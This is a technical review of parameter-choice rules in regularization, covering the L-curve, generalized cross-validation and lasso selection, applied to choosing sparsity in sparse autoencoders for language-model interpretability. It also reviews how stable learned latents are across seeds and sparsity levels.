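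Becker (2010), in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto*, sketches the short proof. Suppose a rule that uses only the data converges. It must then give the exact solution whenever the data contain no noise. Take noise-free data sets $y_1, y_2, \dots$, produced by different signals, that approach another noise-free data set $y$. The rule gives the exact solution for each $y_n$. But each $y_n$ could also be a noisy measurement of $y$, with less noise each time, so the rule's answers must approach the solution for $y$. This would mean that nearby data always have nearby solutions, which is false in an ill-posed problem. A rule that also takes the noise level as an input avoids the contradiction because it can give different answers for the same data at different noise levels.

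The theorem concerns the worst case, which *The quasi-optimality criterion in the linear functional strategy* (2017) describes as an adversary choosing the noise. Becker shows that the theorem carries over to random noise for some classes of probability distribution but not for others. According to *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020), the theorem doesn't cover problems with finitely many dimensions, although any rule that works for them must depend on the number of dimensions. An SAE has finitely many dimensions, so the theorem doesn't rule out choosing its penalty from the data.

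Extra assumptions or measurements can restore convergence. Kindermann and Raik prove that their simplified L-curve converges if the noise is irregular enough, but say that the original L-curve doesn't seem to allow the same kind of proof. The simplified version converges at the best possible rate only if the signal is not too smooth, a limitation similar to Hanke's objection. Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2020), in *Beyond the Bakushinkii veto*, instead use repeated measurements of the same signal. Averaging these gives an estimate of the noise, and the solution then converges even if the noise distribution is not known in advance.

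Defenders of the L-curve mostly appeal to experience. Hansen and O'Leary accept that anyone can construct a problem on which it fails, but say it is still useful because it "works so well in practice". They tested it on 400 noisy data sets, 200 for each of two signals, and it rarely gave an unsatisfactory $\lambda$. This evidence is limited because both signals came from the same small image-reconstruction problem. *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise* (2018) also reports that rules of this kind are often very successful in practice.

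### Generalized cross-validation

Cross-validation scores a penalty by how well the fitted model predicts data left out of the fit. In its most thorough form, the analyst leaves out one observation, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing value, and repeats this for every observation. For ridge regression, a single fit is enough to compute all of these prediction errors. The error in predicting observation $i$ from the others is $r_i/(1-h_i)$, where $r_i$ is its ordinary residual and $h_i$ is how much its fitted value changes when its observed value changes by one unit.

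Generalized cross-validation, or GCV, which Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979) presented in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, replaces each $h_i$ with the average of them all. The sum of the $h_i$ is the model's degrees of freedom, or df, a measure of how flexibly it can follow the data. For $n$ observations the score is

$$\text{GCV}(\lambda) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\,\|y-\hat y_\lambda\|_2^2}{(1-\text{df}/n)^2},$$

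and the analyst picks the $\lambda$ with the lowest score. A weaker penalty lowers the numerator because the model fits better, but it also lowers the denominator because the model has more freedom. The formula doesn't require the noise level.

Using GCV with the lasso requires knowing the lasso's degrees of freedom. *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (2007) proves that the number of nonzero coefficients is an unbiased estimate of them. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) explains that the lasso's shrinkage exactly offsets, on average, the extra degrees of freedom used by searching for the best-fitting variables instead of fitting a list chosen in advance. *The degrees of freedom of the Lasso for general design matrix* (2011) extends the 2007 result to cases with more variables than observations, which resemble an SAE dictionary with more directions than dimensions.

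The number of variables kept is not a good estimate of degrees of freedom for methods that select variables without shrinking their coefficients. In a simulation in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, best-subset selection kept slightly fewer than 3 variables on average but used about 9 degrees of freedom. With 20 observations, using 3 instead of 9 in the GCV formula would make the score less than half its correct value. A TopK SAE also keeps the largest activations without shrinking them, so $k$ would probably understate its degrees of freedom too.

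### Two nearly equal scores

The earlier lasso example had four orthonormal predictors with least-squares coefficients of 3, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2. Suppose there are 20 observations and the least-squares fit leaves a residual sum of squares of 16. Shrinking a coefficient increases that sum by the square of the shrinkage.

At $\lambda = 0.2$, every coefficient loses 0.2, so the sum is $16 + 4(0.2)^2 = 16.16$. Three variables remain, and the score is

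$$\frac{16.16/20}{(1-3/20)^2} = \frac{0.808}{0.7225} \approx 1.118.$$

At $\lambda = 1.2$, the coefficients lose 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2, so the sum is 19.92. Only A remains, and the score is $0.996/0.9025 \approx 1.104$.

As long as the selected variables stay the same, the score rises with $\lambda$, so the best penalty for each set is the smallest one that produces it. These are the only candidates:

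| Penalty | Variables kept | Residual sum of squares | GCV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 16.00 | 1.250 |
| 0.2 | A, B, C | 16.16 | 1.118 |
| 1.0 | A, B | 19.04 | 1.175 |
| 1.2 | A | 19.92 | 1.104 |
| 3 | none | 27.48 | 1.374 |

The penalty with the best GCV score keeps only A, but one that keeps A, B and C scores only about 1% worse. Penalties between these two keep A and B, and score worse than either.

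A small change in the data would reverse the result. GCV would choose A, B and C if the leftover sum of squares were below about 14.9 instead of 16. Fitting four coefficients leaves 16 degrees of freedom, so a leftover sum of 16 suggests a noise variance of about 1. At that variance, the leftover sum would typically vary by about 5.7 between samples, five times the change needed. Each coefficient would have a standard error of about 1, which puts B and C about one standard error from zero. We can't tell from these data whether B and C matter, but an analyst who reported only the winning penalty would seem to have shown that they don't.

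### Flat minima and correlated noise

Near-ties like this are a known weakness of GCV. Hansen and O'Leary note that the score can be almost flat around its minimum, which makes the minimum hard to locate. In one of their examples, GCV gave a $\lambda$ ten times too small. GCV failed quite often on the same 400 data sets where the L-curve rarely failed. Hansen says that when GCV works, it usually comes very close to the best $\lambda$, whereas the L-curve tends to smooth slightly too much.

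When the minimum is flat, the penalties near it all predict about equally well, but they can select very different variables. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret those variables, though it does little harm if the only goal is prediction.

Correlated noise causes larger errors. GCV assumes that the noise is unrelated from one observation to the next. If neighbouring errors tend to be alike, they help to predict the observation left out, so a model that fits the noise gets a good score. When Hansen and O'Leary smoothed their test data to correlate the noise, GCV failed in every experiment. In the case they plotted, its score kept improving as $\lambda$ fell, until $\lambda$ reached the limit set by rounding error. The L-curve still had a clear corner at about $\lambda = 0.0003$, which gave a solution with the smallest possible error. But it had another corner near the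 rounding limit, which they had to exclude by setting a generous upper bound on the size of the solution.

*Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) also finds that ordinary GCV misjudges the error on new data when samples are correlated, and derives a corrected version that finds the best ridge penalty. Tokens from the same text are hardly independent, so using GCV on a language model's activations would require a similar correction. It is also unclear what should count as noise. A model computes its activations almost exactly, so an SAE's reconstruction error is mostly structure missing from its dictionary, and there is no reason to expect that structure to behave like independent random errors.

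*Asymptotic Optimality of $C_L$ and Generalized Cross-Validation in Ridge Regression* (Li, 1986) proves that, with enough data, the penalty GCV chooses does as well as the best possible ridge penalty, but only if the predictors' eigenvalues vary widely. The eigenvalues measure how much the predictors vary in different directions. They are all equal for orthonormal predictors, so the guarantee wouldn't cover ridge regression on the example above.

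### Why the best penalty for prediction selects the wrong variables

The lasso penalty that predicts best often selects the wrong variables, even when the analyst knows exactly what that penalty is. The lasso shrinks the coefficients of relevant and irrelevant variables by the same amount, so a penalty large enough to remove the irrelevant ones also shrinks the relevant ones enough to make predictions worse. The best penalty for prediction is a compromise between these effects, and it is usually too small to remove every irrelevant variable.

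Suppose the predictors are orthonormal and only the first matters, with a true coefficient of 3. Because of noise, least squares gives it a coefficient of 3.2 and gives an irrelevant predictor 0.5. Removing the irrelevant predictor takes a penalty of at least 0.5. A penalty of 0.5 shrinks the first coefficient to 2.7, which leaves a squared error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. A penalty of 0.35 keeps the irrelevant predictor, with coefficients of 2.85 and 0.15, but halves the squared error to $0.15^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.045$.

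Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, calculated how often the best penalty for prediction selects the right model. With one relevant variable among $d$ orthonormal predictors, this penalty selects the right model only if noise pushes the relevant coefficient away from zero by at least as much as it moves any other coefficient. A single penalty can then cancel that error and remove all the irrelevant variables. By symmetry, the relevant coefficient has the largest error with probability $1/d$, and half the time that error points away from zero. With this penalty, the lasso therefore selects the right model with probability $1/(2d)$, which is 5% for ten variables. Neither more data nor a stronger effect raises this probability. With two predictors, it is 1/4 even if they are correlated.

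They also simulated 100 data sets for each of three correlations between neighbouring predictors (0, 0.5 and 0.9). The table gives the range across the three correlations.

| Observations | Right model selected, one relevant variable of two | Right model selected, two relevant variables of four |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16–26% | 15–20% |
| 400 | 23–27% | 9–15% |
| 4,000 | 21–24% | 15–20% |

A hundred times more data made no clear difference. Yet the lasso's squared error averaged only 46% to 67% of the error from ordinary least squares, so the penalty reduced error as the analyst had intended when tuning it. Leng and colleagues say their results are not a criticism of the lasso, since prediction is the main goal in most applications.

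Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, found that the penalty that minimizes the true prediction error can become worse at selecting the right variables as data accumulate, if the number of variables also grows. In their example, one variable is correlated with a single partner and all the others are independent, so the correct selection is just the partner. With this penalty, the probability of selecting a wrong set approaches 1, and the selected set contains many irrelevant variables. Cross-validation estimates this penalty, so a more accurate estimate would not solve the problem.

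A larger penalty can select the right variables. Estimating a fixed number of coefficients as precisely as the data allow requires a penalty that falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of observations $n$ grows. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that with a penalty falling somewhat more slowly, the probability of selecting the right set approaches 1, even with far more variables than observations. The main conditions are that each variable is directly related to few others, that these relationships are not too weak, and that a version of the irrepresentable condition holds. If that last condition clearly fails, as with the decoy in the earlier example, the larger penalty doesn't select the right set either.

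### What an analyst can conclude from each rule

If the signal isn't very smooth, a clear corner in the L-curve is good reason to think that the solution as a whole balances fit and noise sensibly. But the corner isn't evidence that any particular component belongs in the solution.

If the errors are close to independent, a low GCV score is evidence that the model predicts well. An analyst who wants to interpret the variables should also report the other sets with nearly the same score, such as {A} and {A, B, C} in the example. According to Leng and colleagues, tuning for prediction tends to include irrelevant variables rather than exclude relevant ones. A variable's absence from the model is therefore better evidence that it lacks a strong effect than its presence is that it has one. Leng and colleagues suggest treating the selected set as a first list, then setting coefficients below some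 threshold to zero.

If the aim is to avoid false discoveries, the penalty should target them directly. Meinshausen and Bühlmann do this for networks of $p$ variables, in which they run a lasso for each variable to find the others it is linked to. Their penalty is

$$\lambda(\alpha) = \frac{2\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,z\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{2p^2}\right),$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the variable being predicted, and $z(q)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. Under their assumptions, the probability of joining any two truly separate parts of the network is at most $\alpha$. They tested it on a simulated network of 1,000 variables and 1,747 links, with 600 observations and $\alpha$ set to 0.05. The lasso found 1,109 true links and only 2 false ones, but it missed 638. A link that appears under this penalty is therefore probably real, while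 a missing link means little.

All these rules take the predictors as given, but an SAE learns its dictionary. Because mixing features can lower the error, an SAE could learn the wrong directions even with a penalty chosen for low reconstruction error on new data.

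## Rules proposed for choosing an SAE's sparsity

Researchers usually choose an SAE's L0 by eye, which is less formal than using the L-curve or cross-validation. They train SAEs at several values of L0, plot the reconstruction error at each, and pick a point where the error looks acceptable and the explanations look short enough to read. The plot resembles an L-curve, with L0 in place of the size of the solution, so researchers may be tempted to look for a corner.

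### Looking for a corner in the error curve

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, report a sweep long enough to show whether there is one. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 12,288 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2 Small.

| L0 | Normalized squared error | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0628 | |
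| 64 | 0.0495 | −21% |
| 128 | 0.0369 | −25% |
| 256 | 0.0237 | −36% |
| 512 | 0.0080 | −66% |
| 1,024 | 0.000165 | −98% |
| 2,048 | 0.000208 | +26% |

On linear axes this curve bends gently, because each extra latent reduces the error by less than the one before, and the bend's apparent position depends on the range plotted. On logarithmic axes, which the L-curve requires, there is no such bend below 512 latents. The error falls faster with each doubling of the number of latents, and the only sharp corner is between 512 and 1,024. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, and about that many independent directions are enough to reconstruct any vector if the coefficients can have either sign. The corner therefore probably reflects the number of dimensions and is weak evidence of how many features are active.

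Some researchers use a second measure alongside reconstruction error. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to TopK SAEs and searches on validation data for the coefficient that gives the highest average monosemanticity (roughly, how consistently a latent responds to one kind of thing), provided that the error is no worse than without the penalty. Other researchers can repeat this search, unlike a choice by eye. But it runs separately for each $k$, so it doesn't determine how many latents should be active.

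### Description length

Minimum description length, or MDL, is a general principle for choosing between models. The best model is the one that allows the shortest complete message describing the data. Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, applied it to dictionaries learned from images. Their message has three parts, the reconstruction errors $E$, the coefficients $A$ and the dictionary $D$, with a total length of

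$$L(Y) = L(E) + L(A) + L(D).$$

*An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) chooses how many directions to use for an image patch by trying to shorten a two-part message. The first part describes the reconstruction error, and the second describes the active directions and their coefficients. Using more directions shortens the first part and lengthens the second. The algorithm starts with no active directions, adds whichever one shortens the message most, and stops when no addition would shorten it. With 250 directions in the dictionary, going from four active directions to five takes about 5.6 more bits to specify which ones they are, one bit for the new coefficient's sign, and a few more for its size. The algorithm adds a fifth direction only if that saves more bits than this in describing the error. Users don't have to set a penalty, and the paper notes that the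 best number of active directions can vary from one sample to the next.

The method also removes directions that make the average message longer. On a set of natural images, it ended with 250 directions and 4.08 bits per pixel, about half the 8 bits per pixel of the raw images. The message length depends on how precisely the message has to describe the data, although Ramírez and Sapiro call their algorithms parameter free. For images, the 256 possible pixel values determine that precision. A language model's activations have no equally natural step size, so a researcher would have to choose one.

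Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, brought the principle to SAEs. They ignore the cost of sending the dictionary, which becomes negligible when it is spread over enough data, and they don't count bits for the error. Instead they fix a maximum error and compare only SAEs that meet it. For an SAE with $D$ latents and $B$ bits per activation, the message for one token takes at most about

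$$DL \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, since each active latent needs $B$ bits for its strength and $\log_2 D$ bits to identify it. Suppose an SAE with 32,768 latents reaches the required error at an L0 of 50. At 7 bits per activation, its message takes $50 \times 22 = 1{,}100$ bits. In an SAE with about a million latents, each active latent costs 27 bits, so the larger SAE gives a shorter message only if it needs 40 or fewer. A lower L0 is therefore not always better.

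Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of a public SAE for GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, which needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme is a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, where only one entry is active at a time. They report 13,993 bits for this scheme, but their formula gives only about 2,006, of which 1,999 identify the entry. The SAE still has the shortest message, though by a smaller margin than they report, and it loses 7% of the variance while the other two schemes are exact. The total for the last scheme should also include the bits needed to send its dictionary, which would be larger than any data set.

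They then applied the method to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using SAEs with about the same error on test images. The shortest message came from an SAE of intermediate sparsity, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Wider SAEs with a lower L0 had latents that looked like whole digits from the data, and narrower ones with a higher L0 had latents for small fragments. The result is encouraging, but it relies on the researchers' judgement that strokes are the right parts of a digit.

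MDL also differs from a plain sparsity penalty on when to merge features. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". Three latents always give a lower L0. But if A and B are independent, encoding which latents are active takes 0.954 bits per input with three latents and 0.938 with two, so MDL favors two. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, three latents need only 0.685 bits. MDL starts to favor three latents when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of only about 0.17. So if A and B are the model's real features, MDL will often favor an extra latent for their combination.

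Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object on more practical grounds that MDL can't choose an L0 for an SAE of a given width, because it requires candidates with nearly equal error. At a fixed width, the maximum error the researcher allows largely determines L0. The older version of the method avoids this problem because it counts bits for the error too. But it also rewards a dictionary for any reduction in error, including one that comes from mixing features.

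### Overlap between decoder directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that ignores reconstruction error. It is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the SAE's $h$ decoder directions $d_i$:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|.$$

The idea is that features have nearly perpendicular directions, so latents that each capture one feature should overlap very little. If two latents both contain some of a third feature, with weights $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, their cosine changes from 0 to $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, which is 0.09 when both weights are 0.3. An L0 that is too low or too high makes latents mix features, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ should be lowest at the correct L0.

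In the 50-feature toy model, the metric was lowest at the best L0 both for a full-sized SAE, where that was 11, and for an SAE with only 25 latents, where it was about 7.6. When the 50 features were squeezed into 40 dimensions, so that they had to overlap, the minimum was still at roughly 11.

The measure averages over every pair, so it responds mainly to widespread mixing. If 1% of latents share a component with a weight of 0.3, this affects only one pair in 10,000 and raises the average by about 0.00001 at most, whereas random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B already have an average of about 0.017. The measure would therefore probably miss absorption within a few families of latents. It also doesn't distinguish mixing by the SAE from overlap in the model, so if a network gives related features similar directions, the correct dictionary may not have the lowest score.

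For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with three seeds at each L0. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier does when it can use only a few latents, on more than 100 labelled tasks. On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, the elbow, just above the sharp rise, was at an L0 of about 200, where probing also worked best.

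The rule for the toy model was to take the minimum, but here it is to take the elbow, which again has to be read off a curve by eye. If the researchers chose the elbow because it matched the probing scores, the match is weaker evidence than it looks. An L0 of 200 isn't always best for probing, either. In the first-letter experiments on Gemma 2 2B described earlier, the best L0 was between 25 and 100. Those experiments used other SAEs and scored single latents, whereas a classifier with 16 latents can recombine a split feature.

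On another layer of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between about 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measured how strongly training inputs projected onto each BatchTopK decoder direction. Most inputs should have a projection near zero if a latent captures one feature, but many should have a clearly positive or negative projection if it mixes several. The projections were widely spread at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and much closer to zero at 200. At 750 the central peak was narrower still, but a large hump of strong positive projections also appeared. They suspect that some latents were cleaner at 750 than at 200 while others had started to mix features. BatchTopK's single threshold can't correct this, so if they are right, even a perfect rule for choosing the average L0 would leave the sparsity wrong for some latents.

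They trust the measure more for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values, especially low ones, than for finding the best one, because its minimum can be very broad and it doesn't track probing closely at high L0. They recommend using it alongside other evaluations where these exist. It could be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled tasks to test an SAE on.

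It also requires training a series of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to avoid this by adjusting L0 during a single run, starting high and moving down in the direction that lowered $c_{\text{dec}}$. This worked very well on toy data. On language models, the slope near the right value was shallow and $c_{\text{dec}}$ took many steps to respond, so the method easily overshot. It also needed careful tuning of its starting L0, learning rate and step limits, which undercuts the goal of avoiding many training runs.

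### Letting training set L0

Another approach is to let L0 be determined during training. The JumpReLU SAEs trained on toy data did this, settling near the true L0 of 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. They used a training method from Anthropic in which the penalty on a latent levels off as its activation grows, so it is close to a fixed penalty for being active. This may explain why the coefficient mattered little. When features are perpendicular, leaving out a feature of strength $m$ adds $m^2$ to the squared error. If active features are nearly always strong, any fixed penalty well below their usual $m^2$, but high enough to deter spurious activations, gives the same L0.

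A language model's features may not have such a clear gap between weak and absent, in which case L0 would change steadily with the coefficient. On Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU SAEs held up better than BatchTopK at high L0. They suspect that each latent's threshold stayed near its correct value, which is different from L0 itself settling at one value. In *SynthSAEBench*, they adjusted the coefficient automatically to hold JumpReLU SAEs at L0s both below and above the true value. They used an older JumpReLU training method, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result shows that JumpReLU SAEs don't always return to the true L0.

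Other designs set the number of active latents separately for each input. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, had a language model rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10 and trained a linear probe to predict the rating from activations. The predicted rating sets $k$. In their example on Pythia-160M, $k$ ran from 103 for the simplest texts to 394 for the most complex. The researcher still chooses the minimum and maximum $k$ and how steeply it rises between them. Also, a text that is hard to read doesn't necessarily have more active features at a given layer.

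Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, instead train a small network alongside the SAE to predict the best $k$ for each input. To stop the network from activating every latent, they add a penalty that grows quickly once the average $k$ passes a target set by the researcher. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) similarly treats matches between tokens and features as a limited resource to allocate. Methods like these may distribute active latents more sensibly, but they don't determine how many there should be on average.

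Lee and colleagues' design, top-AFA, does try to derive the number from the input. If the active directions are nearly perpendicular, the length of the list of activations, $\|f\|_2$, should be close to the length of the activation vector, $\|z\|_2$. Top-AFA therefore activates the strongest latents until the two lengths match as closely as possible. The theorem behind this says that, if no two of the $h$ directions have a cosine above $\varepsilon$ in absolute value,

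$$\frac{\|z\|_2^2}{1+\varepsilon(h-1)} \;\le\; \|f\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|z\|_2^2}{1-\varepsilon(h-1)}.$$

The upper limit makes sense only if $\varepsilon(h-1)$ is below 1. With 12,288 latents, that requires every cosine to be below about 0.00008, which is impossible in 768 dimensions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the two lengths are close, though they might be in practice.

On three layers of GPT-2 Small, top-AFA used between 2,037 and 2,104 active latents at the recommended setting. Because there are more active directions than dimensions, infinitely many other sets of latent activations would give the same reconstruction. The reconstruction is excellent, but the explanation isn't usefully sparse. Lee and colleagues present the design as removing the need to tune $k$, but its results depend heavily on a loss coefficient. On one layer, changing the coefficient from 1/16 to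 1/128 reduced L0 from 2,344 to 315, and the SAE with 315 active latents had about twice the error of a TopK SAE with 32 active latents.

### Whether the rules agree

Sparse probing and $c_{\text{dec}}$ both give about 200 active latents on the layers where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared them, while top-AFA gives about ten times as many on a smaller model. The comparison is indirect because the models differ, but the gap is too large to attribute to the model alone.

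MDL and $c_{\text{dec}}$ can conflict even on the same data. In the example with features A and B, MDL favours a third latent for the combination once their correlation passes about 0.17, because the extra latent shortens the message. But if A and B are perpendicular and equally strong, that latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two, so it raises $c_{\text{dec}}$, which is lower when directions overlap less. A researcher who thinks sparsity sets the level of description might reasonably prefer MDL, while one who thinks there is a correct L0 has more reason to use $c_{\text{dec}}$.

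*SynthSAEBench* would allow a direct test of these rules, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built it to compare SAE designs. Its true features are known, and an SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one GPU, so training at ten values of L0 with five seeds each would take less than a day. Researchers would use each rule to choose an L0 without access to the true features, then check how close that choice came to the best one. They would have to decide beforehand what "best" means, because the measures can disagree. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths more variable, every design's latents matched the true directions better but became worse at detecting when the features were present.

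The benchmark would also suit some rules more than others. Its features have nearly perpendicular directions, as $c_{\text{dec}}$ and top-AFA assume, and most are clearly either on or off, which should help JumpReLU training settle. A rule that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a language model. Rules that succeed should then be tested on a second version, in which correlated features point in similar directions and many activations are weak.

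## Whether SAE features survive a change of sparsity

None of these rules reliably picks an L0 for a language model, so it matters how many of an SAE's latents would reappear at a different L0. Peng and colleagues measured this as a check on their experiments with embedding models. They took TopK SAEs of three sizes for Google's Gemini embedding model and Nvidia's Nemotron embedding model, and trained new ones of the same sizes with 128 active latents per input instead of 32 or 64. They then counted how many latents they could pair one to one between the old and new SAEs at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Gemini, they also retrained the original SAEs with a new random seed and the same $k$ to see how many latents change even at a fixed sparsity.

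| Latents in the SAE | Change in $k$ | Gemini latents matched | Nemotron latents matched | Gemini latents matched, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 to 128 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 to 128 | 72.0% | 80.2% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 to 128 | 50.3% | 55.5% | 54.5% |

Between 72% and 80% of latents survived the change in $k$ in the two smaller dictionaries, and about half did in the largest. Some of the lost latents would have disappeared even if only the seed had changed. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, 1,147 had no match after $k$ changed, compared with 532 after only the seed changed. If the losses from retraining and from changing $k$ are additive, retraining accounts for almost half of the loss in that SAE, about a third in the smallest and more than nine-tenths in the largest.

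These results don't show that large dictionaries hardly depend on sparsity, because $k$ only doubled for the largest SAE but quadrupled for the other two. The smallest SAE is also unusual, because with 128 active latents it uses a quarter of its dictionary on every input. The seed control covers only the original values of $k$, so if SAEs with 128 active latents vary more between seeds, some of the apparent effect of sparsity is extra variation between runs. Each percentage also comes from a single pair of SAEs.

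Peng and colleagues also counted the latents that had a match in every larger SAE they had trained. For the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents and a $k$ of 32, the share was 72.6%. The five larger SAEs had a $k$ of 64 or 128, so these latents survived an increase in both $k$ and dictionary size. Raising the starting SAE's $k$ to 128 lowered the share to 58.7%, while changing only the seed left it at 72.7%. For Nemotron, the share fell less, from 69.4% to 63.6%, and for Nemotron's 32,768-latent SAE it rose slightly, from 38.9% to 41.5%. Peng and colleagues take this as support for the usual practice of raising $k$ along with dictionary size.

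### Stability across seeds at different sparsity levels

A latent that disappears when only the seed changes is unlikely to survive a change of sparsity, so overlap between seeds is a rough upper limit on overlap between sparsity levels. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only about 30% of their latents. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. Overlap fell with higher $k$ and larger dictionaries, and rose with longer training. The effect of $k$ is evidence against absorption as the main cause of the disagreement. Absorption is worse at low L0, so it should make SAEs with a low $k$ agree least, but they agreed most.

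Gerasimov and colleagues measured the stability of each latent separately. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs have a match and unstable if at most 5% do. They then compared other values of $k$ and other SAE designs on the same layer.

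| SAE design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
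| Standard (L1) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Standard (L1) | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |

For TopK, each increase in $k$ improved the reconstruction and reduced the stable share. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active latents leaves training less freedom to reach different solutions. This can't fully explain the results, because tripling the number of active latents in JumpReLU SAEs hardly changed their stability. JumpReLU may differ because it learns a threshold for each latent. Its ability to use more latents on some inputs than on others seems a less likely explanation, because BatchTopK SAEs can do this too and were almost exactly as unstable as TopK SAEs at a $k$ of 64.

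The L1 SAEs were the most stable, but their reconstructions were poor. With 91 active latents, they explained slightly less variance than TopK SAEs with 32. Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, but Song and colleagues found that the standard L1 design was the least consistent of those they compared. Differences in training may explain the conflict. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) initially reported in their benchmark *SAEBench* that L1 SAEs had less absorption than other designs, but after they improved the training method, L1 SAEs had the most. They think the original result came from many dead latents, which never fire. Dead latents could also lower a consistency score, because a latent that never trains stays close to its random starting direction.

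The largest effect of sparsity reported so far also involves dead latents. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds at each of three values of $k$. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other seeds. The stable share was 64.2% at $k = 64$, 55.7% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$.

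At a $k$ of 256, 69.3% of the latents were dead, compared with at most 1.4% at the lower values. About 16% of the latents that fired regularly were stable, so dead latents explain only part of the drop. Lim and colleagues also tried a separate cut-off for each $k$, based on how similar unrelated latents are, and the match rate at 256 still reached only 15%. But 256 is an extreme setting, because it is the largest number of active latents for which the classical condition for a unique code can hold in a layer with 512 dimensions. Training also seems to have gone badly, since most of the dictionary was unused, and a better recipe might give a different figure. The fall from 64.2% to 55.7% is a better guide to what happens at the sparsity levels people use.

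Other training choices can matter more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 40 to 320 active latents on the same layer of the same model. At every sparsity level, fewer than 10% of latents had a decoder similarity above 0.7 with any latent in an SAE trained from another seed. The average similarity between a latent and its best match was at most 0.32, compared with about 0.18 for random directions and 0.79 in Lim and colleagues' SAEs.

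Jedryszek and Crook used twice as many latents and a different training recipe. Lim and colleagues trained every run on the same data in the same order, which they think makes seeds easier to match. When Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared weights, the share of working latents with a match rose to about 50%, but the penalty shut down roughly 90% of the dictionary. They suspect much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

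TopK SAEs are more stable at a low $k$, but that doesn't mean a low $k$ is correct. In the toy models described earlier, setting L0 too low favoured particular mixtures of features, so SAEs trained with different seeds could learn the same wrong latents.

### How the matching rule changes the percentages

The figures above are hard to compare because each study counts matches differently. The rule for counting matches can change the result a great deal, even for the same SAEs.

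| SAEs | Result with a looser rule | Result with a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, $k$ of 64 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 75%, average chance of a match in another run | 52%, match in at least 95% of runs |
| Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | 65%, match in at least one of eight other runs | 42%, match in one other run |
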